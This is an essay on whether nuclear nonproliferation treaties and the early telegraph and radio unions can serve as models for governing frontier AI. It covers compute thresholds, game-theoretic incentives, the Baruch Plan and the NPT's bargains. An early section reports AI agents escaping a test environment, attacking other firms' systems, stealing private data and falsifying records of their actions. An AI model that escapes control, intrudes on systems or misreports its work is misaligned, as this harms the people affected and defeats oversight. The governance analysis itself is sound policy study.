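# Nonproliferation Treaties and the Early International Telecommunication Union as Models for Governing Advanced AI

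## The treaties, the telecommunication unions and the problem of governing AI across borders

Arms-control and nonproliferation treaties limit which weapons states may build, hold or pass on, and several have an agency that checks compliance. Telegraph and radio unions, the first founded in 1865, gave national networks common technical rules so that messages could cross borders. They grew into today's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). People who want international rules for advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them, also called frontier AI) borrow from both kinds of institution, though more often from the nuclear treaties than from the telegraph unions. Whether either model would work depends largely on what kind of problem AI poses between states, which in turn depends on how and where companies build the technology.

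### How a frontier model comes about, and who builds one

A frontier model starts as a long list of random numbers, called weights, in a data centre full of specialised chips. During a training run, the model receives fragments of text and predicts the next one. A program measures how far off the prediction was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After trillions of fragments, the developers train the model further on tasks they can score, such as programming. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips to run them has the model.

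Would-be regulators look at chips first because training a large model takes so many of them. Developers measure compute, the computing power that goes into a model, in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. This would take about ten weeks on 20,000 chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second, or some 3,800 years on one such chip. A training run therefore needs a big building and a big power supply. But the model's weights, at two bytes each, take up only two terabytes and fit on a portable drive.

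Few countries can combine the compute, energy, talent and data that Uppsala University (2026) lists as the ingredients of advanced AI. The memo describes two unattractive options for other countries. They can adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind permanently. It favours a third option, in which mid-sized economies pool their resources and build their own models. The United States and China lead. The American developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters.

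The risks of AI extend beyond the companies that build it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a system that acts on its own through software) had escaped a secure area during testing and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. Fortune (2026) added that the same agent had tried to compromise customers of another firm, Modal. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Robert Trager (2026) describes a larger episode, in which about 1,200 agents stole private information and falsified the records of what they had done. An agent that reaches the internet can reach machines in any country, and stolen model weights can cross borders just as easily.

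Decisions about who can use a model also affect people in other countries. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline, then let roughly a hundred American institutions regain access first. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, objects that the approved partners were American while the people affected live everywhere. More than 20 governments, including the United States and China, had already agreed in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".

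### The older institutions in brief

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968, took effect in 1970 and has about 190 member states. It recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and the others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and keep it out of military programmes. It now also verifies compliance with the NPT. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) puts the IAEA's membership at 178 states.

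The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force in 1997. Its 193 members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague verifies that they comply. The OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA, so the "IAEA for X" idea has been put into practice at least once.

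The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) aims to eliminate biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and has more than 180 parties. It has no inspectorate, so members who suspect a violation rely on consultation.

The telegraph and radio unions, by contrast, aimed to make national networks work together. Twenty states founded the International Telegraph Union at a conference in Paris in 1865. According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the first international telephone rules followed in 1885 and the first radio rules in 1906. The telegraph and radio conventions merged in 1932 to form the ITU, which now has 194 member states.

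### How the comparison entered the AI debate

Scholars discussed the IAEA as a model for AI before companies did. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites examples from 2019 and 2021. The idea reached a wide public on 22 May 2023, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant systems dramatically more capable than even human-level AI. Under their proposal, any project above a threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual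 countries could follow.

Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he would be "favorable" to an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. Global News reported that he added that only member states could create one. He and OpenAI may not have had the same kind of body in mind. The Associated Press account in Fortune (2023) described the IAEA as knowledge-based, with some regulatory powers, while OpenAI's proposed agency would have had more regulatory power than that. The IAEA itself cannot give orders. Wasil and colleagues explain that it reports to member states and the UN Security Council and leaves sanctions to them. "An IAEA for AI" has meant anything from a panel of experts to a licensing authority, so people who endorse the phrase may disagree about most of what the agency would do.

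Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected in June that nuclear weapons require particular materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, whereas AI is software meant for mass use and is hard to contain. They also saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, while Hiroshima had shown that nuclear weapons did. Their proposed alternatives included an expanded role for the ITU, because it combines standards with regulations that states revise regularly. The telecommunication precedent thus entered the public debate as a rival to the nuclear one, within weeks of it.

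Afina and Lewis's point about containment still has force. Their point about evidence is weaker now, since there are documented cases of systems escaping their developers' control. But they asked for evidence of catastrophe, and an intrusion into a software company, however alarming, falls well short of that.

The UN started with modest steps. In 2023 Guterres set up an advisory body, which he called a starting point in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* (Gokmen, 2026) reported that by July 2026 there was also a scientific panel of 40 members and a first "Global Dialogue on AI Governance" in Geneva. Neither the panel nor the dialogue has inspectors. Accascina complains that the UN deals with AI only after it leaves the laboratory, and points to the IAEA as proof that an international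 body can work inside the facilities of a dangerous industry.

Calls for stronger measures multiplied. In September 2025, more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates, asked for international "red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026) reported that Altman repeated the IAEA comparison in New Delhi in February 2026. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and executives warned that they might be close to automating AI research. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* covered that statement alongside a declaration from Rome that addressed the AI and nuclear races together.

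The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) launched on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

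The call is not binding and sets no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the list of signatories. Russia was also missing, so none of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states signed at the launch.

In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and a registry of serious incidents. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The summit's formal request, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, was only that states "begin discussions". Guterres leaves office at the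 end of December, so someone else will have to follow up.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Hatz's review is the most systematic assessment of what comparisons between AI and the nuclear domain have produced. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports, then searched their reference lists. She included works that mainly sought insight into AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War strategy. She excluded works that did not engage with an actual nuclear case or theory, works without recommendations, and proposals to extend existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

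Some authors study the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed attempts at international control after the war. The philosopher Toby Ord looks at how Soviet spies got through Manhattan Project security. He concludes that nobody should postpone AI safety work until just before the decisive breakthrough, because rivals would be close behind even with wartime secrecy. A larger strategic literature deals with rivalry and deterrence. In one of its models, by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety can raise the total risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

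The works on international institutions and agreements examine the "IAEA for AI" most closely, and most of them stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies dominate AI, and governments disagree about the danger. Mauricio Baker partly disagrees with this assessment. He thinks that if states focus on chips and develop verification methods in advance, checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as hard as checking compliance with a nuclear one, which states have managed to do. Other researchers doubt that verification can rely so heavily on chips, because chips emit no radiation and copied model weights have no nuclear counterpart. Works on the remaining problem area, domestic safety regulation, study how governments license nuclear power plants and assign liability for accidents. Hatz finds this group the most optimistic.

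Her main conclusion is that an analogy can be useful without being a template. Nuclear history gives analysts a vocabulary (deterrence, stability, verification) for saying exactly how AI differs. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance, and an AI treaty that froze one country's lead would invite the same suspicion. Ambitious ideas are also easier to discuss now because serious people once proposed such things.

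This seems right as a description of how scholars use the comparison, but it is weaker evidence that the comparison helps. The selection rules favour people who had already decided that the nuclear case offered lessons, and a review of arguments cannot show that any borrowed mechanism would work. A search for nuclear lessons also reveals little about telegraphs. Maas and Villalobos (2023) searched more broadly in *International AI Institutions* and found 49 proposals for new AI institutions across seven models, from scientific panels to enforcement agencies. They include the ITU among the existing bodies that states might adapt to AI.

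### Why some agreements hold by themselves

The telegraph treaties and the nuclear treaties address different problems, and two small tables show exactly how the problems differ. In each cell, the first number is the first state's payoff and the second is the second state's. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters for now.

Suppose two states want to connect their telegraph lines and must choose between technical standards A and B. The first state already uses A, the second uses B, and switching costs money.

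| | Second state uses A | Second state uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First state uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First state uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination problem. The states may haggle for a long time over which standard to adopt. But once they have settled on A, the second state has no reason to defect, even though it would have preferred B. If it switches alone, the lines no longer connect and its payoff falls from 2 to 0. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, and a breach is obvious at once because messages stop arriving.

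Now take two AI rivals, each of which can hold back the development of dangerous systems or race ahead.

| | Second rival restrains | Second rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First rival races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both rivals prefer mutual restraint (3, 3) to a mutual race (1, 1). Yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other restrains, racing yields 4 instead of 3, and if the other races, racing yields 1 instead of 0. Without something further, they therefore end up at (1, 1). This is a restraint problem, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, and merely signing a treaty does not change it.

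A treaty can change the incentive to race by adding a penalty for cheating. Racing is worth exactly 1 more than restraint whatever the rival does, so if inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p* and the cheat then loses an amount *c*, restraint becomes the better choice once *p* × *c* exceeds 1. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty a little above 1.1 is enough. If they catch one in four, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is more than a successful cheat stands to win. Poor inspection therefore requires very severe penalties, which states rarely agree to in advance.

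Repetition can also help sustain restraint. Suppose each rival holds back as long as the other does, races forever after a breach, and values the next round at a fraction *d* of the present one. Steady restraint is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is worth more if *d* is above one third, which is not a demanding condition for two governments that expect to face each other for decades. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be a next round. Trager thinks that Washington and Beijing each believe they must outpace the other to become the dominant military and economic power. A government that expects a lead in AI to settle the contest permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

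The most disputable number is the 4 for racing alone. If racing alone would probably produce a system that its own developer cannot control, the payoff might be 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Restraint would then be the best reply to restraint, and the rivals would need good reason to trust each other but not much threat of punishment. Something like this may have happened with nuclear weapons. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread. They doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until those powers understand the danger in a similar way. On this view, a scientific panel without inspectors could still matter a great deal if it changed governments' beliefs about the payoffs.

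AI diplomacy in practice involves both problems. Agreeing on a common format for incident reports resembles the problem in the telegraph table, since everyone gains from comparable reports and gains nothing from a private format. The duty to report an embarrassing incident is closer to the problem in the second table.

### Four tests of a workable agreement

An international agreement on advanced AI would have to pass four tests to be workable.

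1. The states that matter join. For frontier models that means the United States and China before anyone else, and neither signed the call of September 2026. A telegraph union could start with willing neighbours and grow. A pact of restraint that leaves out a leading developer may simply hand it the 4.

2. Others can check compliance. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme as a member of the BWC, and Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed it, since the convention had no means of detecting it.

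3. Breaking the rules costs more than it gains. Detection alone is not enough here. The IAEA can report a violation, but other governments have to make it expensive, and they may have reasons not to.

4. The rules keep pace with the technology. This was the attraction of the ITU for Afina and Lewis, who pointed to the World Radiocommunication Conference, where states revise the radio rules on a regular schedule. The conference meets every three to four years. About three years separate OpenAI's proposal for an international agency from the escape of its own agents.

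## What states receive in return for accepting limits

Whether the states that matter join a treaty depends on what they get for accepting its limits. The Soviet Union turned down the nuclear deal offered in 1946, but nearly every state eventually accepted the NPT, which offered very different terms.

### The offer the Soviet Union refused

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted its plan. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they concluded that relying on a simple ban would be unrealistic and that inspection would not be enough to make one work.

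The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs, while countries could do peaceful work under licence. Since only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, the existence of any other would be a warning. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with most of them if the scheme collapsed.

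Control of raw materials had to come first. The United States would later give up its bombs, its production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and its laboratory at Los Alamos, on a schedule the consultants left to negotiation. In Atomic Archive's text, they acknowledged that if the plan broke down during the transition, the facilities would still be on American soil and the United States would be in a favourable position.

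Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His main change was to add certain punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The original plan had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a US government history from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and share its know-how, but only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse order.

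| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **What happens early** | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, including in the Soviet Union | States ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| **Who punishes violators** | An international system, with no veto | Each state, under its own laws; the Security Council veto stays |
| **If the process stops after the early steps** | The United States still has its bombs and knows where Soviet uranium is | The United States has no bombs, and a secret Soviet programme could continue |

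Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call Baruch's sequence a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could abandon the process partway through without losing much. Gromyko's sequence shifted the same risk to the United States. Under either plan, the state that moved first could end up restraining itself while its rival pulled ahead.

A fairer schedule might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on his papers to show that he followed the UN talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system,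 where he had a veto. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the US administration had also lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda purposes.

On 30 December, the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from taking effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

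Two AI rivals would face the same quarrel over who goes first, and it would be worse in one respect. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a bomb, but they cannot be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model. A leader that offered to give up a dangerous model would therefore struggle to prove it had done so, and a rival would have reason to keep developing its own.

### What each side gives under the NPT

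The negotiators of the NPT dropped international ownership. They let five states keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and asked all other states to do without them. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* assigns very different duties to the two groups in its main articles.

Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They also may not help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire them, but the five nuclear-weapon states may still assist one another.

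In Article II, non-nuclear states make the corresponding promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. The article does not mention the ability to make them, so a state can enrich uranium, a step towards either reactor fuel or a bomb, without breaking it. Many governments insist on their right to enrich.

Article III obliges non-nuclear states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. A joining state must begin negotiating its safeguards agreement by the day it deposits its papers, and the agreement must take effect within 18 months. Exporters may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. vLex's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* notes that the treaty does not provide for verifying what the nuclear-weapon states do.

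Articles IV and VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contain most of its written commitments to non-nuclear states. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical target, and nobody inspects compliance with it.

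Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, which first tested in October 1964, qualified by a little over two years. India and Pakistan tested later and could join only as non-nuclear states, which would mean giving up their weapons. The cutoff date was already 18 months in the past when the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a bomb in time to qualify.

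The non-nuclear states must therefore meet their main duties almost at once, under inspection, while the five nuclear states have no deadline for the disarmament they promised. This is a milder form of Baruch's sequence. The non-nuclear states did have one strong source of bargaining power, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years and the parties then had to vote on extending it. In 1995 the parties made it permanent, as part of a package that included a stronger review process and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Individual states can still withdraw, but they can no longer use a collective vote on renewal to bargain.

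### Why so many states joined anyway

The largest benefit of joining is probably that a state's neighbours also forgo the bomb, with inspectors to check that they do. None of these articles grants this outright, but for a country with a hostile neighbour and no bomb of its own, it may be worth more than any help with reactors.

Alliances gave some states another reason to accept limits. Japan, West Germany and other allies of the United States could rely on its promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The superpowers also applied pressure. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb. Some security promises are much more reliable than others. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia, the United States and Britain signed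 in 1994, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022.

States also receive technical help. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, told CyberScoop in 2023 (*Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*) that most states are in the IAEA "for the carrots", which range from radiotherapy to nuclear power plants. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson credit the regime's success to American strategic leadership combined with an international agency that others regarded as legitimate. This seems broadly right, but it makes the model harder to copy, because nobody can write an alliance system into an AI treaty. A state outside the American alliances would get less from such a treaty than Japan got from the NPT.

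### The complaints and the conference of 2026

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, brought many complaints to the NPT's Review Conference in New York. In its *Statement by the Republic of Uganda* (2026), the group said that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean states could keep their nuclear arsenals indefinitely. It called Article VI a legal obligation that was neither optional nor conditional. It also objected to modernised weapons, nuclear sharing between allies and the lack of binding promises that nuclear states would not attack non-nuclear ones.

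Members of the Non-Aligned Movement feel they receive too little technology in return for joining the Nonproliferation Treaty. In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), the group called peaceful cooperation part of the treaty's "grand bargain". It complained that groups of exporting countries still unduly restrict sales to developing states, while some states outside the treaty obtain nuclear technology from nuclear-weapon states. If so, a state can sometimes get better access to that technology by staying outside the treaty than by joining it.

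The 2026 NPT Review Conference ran from 27 April to 22 May and ended without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had. A major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the US delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption. An attempt to save the part on improving future reviews also failed, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran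 blocked it.

The disarmament section had shrunk well before the final day. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states, which disagreed on almost everything else, working together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' official account, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last. This included passages on the urgency of disarmament, no first use, and a successor to New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range weapons that expired in February. The last draft also omitted a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. A majority of states managed to keep language supporting the ban on nuclear tests.

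The treaty's obligations remain in force despite all this, and the next review is due in 2031. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do little to follow through. The nuclear states have not fulfilled Article VI's promise of disarmament in more than half a century, yet almost no state has withdrawn, which suggests that most members value their neighbours' restraint more than disarmament. The attacks on Iran may do more damage to the treaty, since they showed that safeguards do not protect a facility from bombing, at least when its owner is in breach.

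### Offering access to AI in return for restraint

Several proposals would adapt this exchange to AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating states would make three commitments, which Hatz summarises as regulating frontier development at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restricting outside states' access to essential inputs, above all chips. Unlike the NPT, the proposal would put duties on the leading states' own developers from the start.

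Emery-Xu and colleagues call a regime "NPT+" when it combines nonproliferation with norms on how states that have a technology may use it. They also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for technologies that are dangerous merely to possess. They acknowledge how much sovereignty states would have to give up under such control. Hatz notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality.

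Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security described to CyberScoop the simplest version of conditional access. Countries that accepted controls on chips and training would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful purposes such as scientific discovery, but could not use them to make biological weapons.

Such an arrangement needs someone who can withdraw access when a member breaks the rules. Klein and Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI. They treat sharing benefits and protecting collective security as separate functions, with no institution in charge of the others. This may well be realistic, but it makes conditional access harder, because a development agency could keep supplying a country that the security body had found in violation.

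A little algebra shows which states an offer of access could win over. Let *A* be the value to a state of the AI it gets inside the treaty, and *O* the value of the best it can get outside. Let *S* be the security it gains from restraint that others would abandon if it stayed out, and *L* the cost of accepting the limits. Joining pays if

(*A* − *O*) + *S* > *L*.

A country with no prospect of training a frontier model loses little by promising not to train one, so *L* is small and even a modest offer may be enough. For the United States and China, *L* is very large, and access would add almost nothing (*A* − *O* is close to zero) because they already have the models. Only the other's restraint, *S*, could persuade either of them to accept limits. An offer of access therefore works best on the states whose restraint matters least, and it leaves the United States and China with the problem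 that defeated the Baruch Plan.

### Can states simply buy AI?

Robichaud doubted in 2023 that the offer of access was worth much. The IAEA helps countries build a nuclear industry, which takes a great deal of capital and expertise, but he saw no clear market failure that would keep AI from spreading. He has been right about price so far. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures showing that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

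Security of supply is a separate issue from price. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The selected American institutions had regained access about two weeks into the suspension. Accascina, who attributes both decisions to the White House, reports that European officials complained publicly about this dependence on Washington. During the suspension, a European hospital or ministry could have been unable to get access at any price.

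Supply did fail in this case, but an interruption of less than three weeks is weak evidence for a treaty. A cautious government could also protect itself by buying from several companies, preferably in more than one country. Still, the episode shows that the market does not guarantee access to the most capable models, and that one government can decide whether others get it. A treaty that guaranteed access would offer states something they cannot buy.

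Article IV shows that a written guarantee may be worth little. Its promise of the "fullest possible exchange" has coexisted for decades with the export restrictions that the Non-Aligned states complain about. For reactor fuel, the IAEA responded by creating a reserve that no single supplier controls. Since 2019 it has kept low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that cannot get fuel elsewhere. The AI counterpart would be a data centre outside the United States and China where an international body held copies of leading models and ran them for members under agreed rules. But the United States would have to let the weights leave the country, which export controls are partly meant to prevent.

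Governments might find it easier to share safety assurance. Britain and the United States already test frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same protection. He proposes a small UN evaluation unit that would start with computing facilities the UN already has. The unit could share test results with every member without giving anyone a dangerous capability, provided it leaves out instructions for misuse. Such results are also hard to buy, since companies have little reason to sell independent evaluations of their own products' faults.

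### What open-weight models do to the offer

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which raises *O*, the value of staying out. Suppose access to the best closed model is worth 10 to a country and a free download is worth 8. Access through the treaty then adds only 2. If the limits take away 3, joining is worthwhile only if it also adds more than 1 in security. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading closed ones by some months, so access to a given closed model gives a country an advantage only until open models catch up.

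Gomes regards open weights as one of the most viable ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. He argues that restricting them without offering an alternative would push users towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight. But he concedes that open weights, which free a country from relying on a foreign supplier, also let anyone remove a model's safeguards, sometimes with only a few dozen training examples.

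A state that downloads a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised processors that AI uses, and an estimate that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A treaty could therefore offer computing time instead of models. Computing time would remain valuable when a new open model appeared, though less so if the model was small enough to run on ordinary servers.

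Computing time would also be easier to withdraw. A provider can cut off access to its servers the day a state breaks the rules, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. For the same reason, a recipient state would prefer the download, since only that protects it against a repeat of June 2026. The more secure a benefit is for the recipient, the less useful it is for enforcement, and the designers of any benefit-sharing scheme have to decide how to balance the two. The offer also depends on cooperation among the main suppliers, because few states would make treaty commitments to get from American companies what Chinese companies were giving away.

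### Could a treaty with two classes of state last?

An AI treaty modelled closely on the NPT would let a few states build frontier models while the others agreed not to. Recognising both the United States and China as frontier states would avoid the suspicion that the Baruch Plan met, at least between those two. It would offer nothing to France, India or the mid-sized economies discussed in Uppsala University's memo.

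Negotiators would also struggle to define which countries qualify as AI powers. The NPT's 1967 cut-off was easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is a single event that other countries can detect. AI capability rises gradually, and a country could be ahead in one area and behind in another. If negotiators announced a future cut-off date, ambitious governments would race to qualify before it. A past date would avoid that race, as it did in the NPT, but would exclude latecomers however safely they worked.

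Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack, whereas the value of AI has no obvious plateau. A state that gave up nuclear weapons in 1970 could still grow as rich as its neighbours, but one that gave up frontier AI might fall further behind every year, in its economy as well as its defences. A bargain that looked acceptable at signature could therefore become intolerable within a decade. Generous access to AI would slow this down, but only for as long as the leading states chose to provide it.

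The case for a treaty with two classes of states is that most countries are already in the lower one. They will not train a frontier model soon with or without a treaty, so they would be better off with one that gave them secure access, test results and some say over the leaders' conduct. For this to work, the leaders would have to accept inspection themselves, which the NPT never required of the five nuclear-weapon states. The lower class would also need to keep its leverage. If the treaty lapsed every five years unless a majority of its members renewed it, these countries could regularly review what they had received before deciding whether to renew, a power the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995.

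## Deciding which materials, chips or models the rules cover

A promise not to build frontier models means little until the parties agree on what counts as one. Earlier negotiators faced the same problem with uranium, poisons and bombers, and solved it in quite different ways. Some of their solutions apply to AI better than the one for uranium, which people usually cite.

### Kilograms and percentages

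The basic unit of nuclear inspection is the "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as roughly the amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in processing. Inspectors plan their visits so that they can conclude at the end of each accounting period that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more.

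Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched at 20% or above and treats it as directly usable in a weapon. Below 20%, the significant quantity rises to 75 kg of uranium-235, or almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium in reactor fuel enriched to 4%.

Enrichment makes a usable boundary partly because it is a single number that a laboratory can measure from a small sample. The boundary also has a physical basis. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Science* that ordinary power-reactor fuel, enriched to 3 to 5%, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and that only a handful of countries can enrich it further. This physical limit does not change with time, so fuel at 4% is no more usable in a bomb today than it was in 1960.

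The choice of 20%, however, was a compromise. Brown and Glaser's *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* traces it to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who had to decide what fuel the United States could export for research reactors. Information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory indicated that uranium at 10% was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad chose 20% anyway because reactors would perform better, and proposed capping how much any one country could hold (31 kg at 20%). The cap soon proved impractical, because a single mid-sized research reactor could have 20 to 30 kg in its core. In 1958 the United States started exporting weapon-grade uranium instead. The 20% line later became the international standard, but without Hafstad's cap on quantity.

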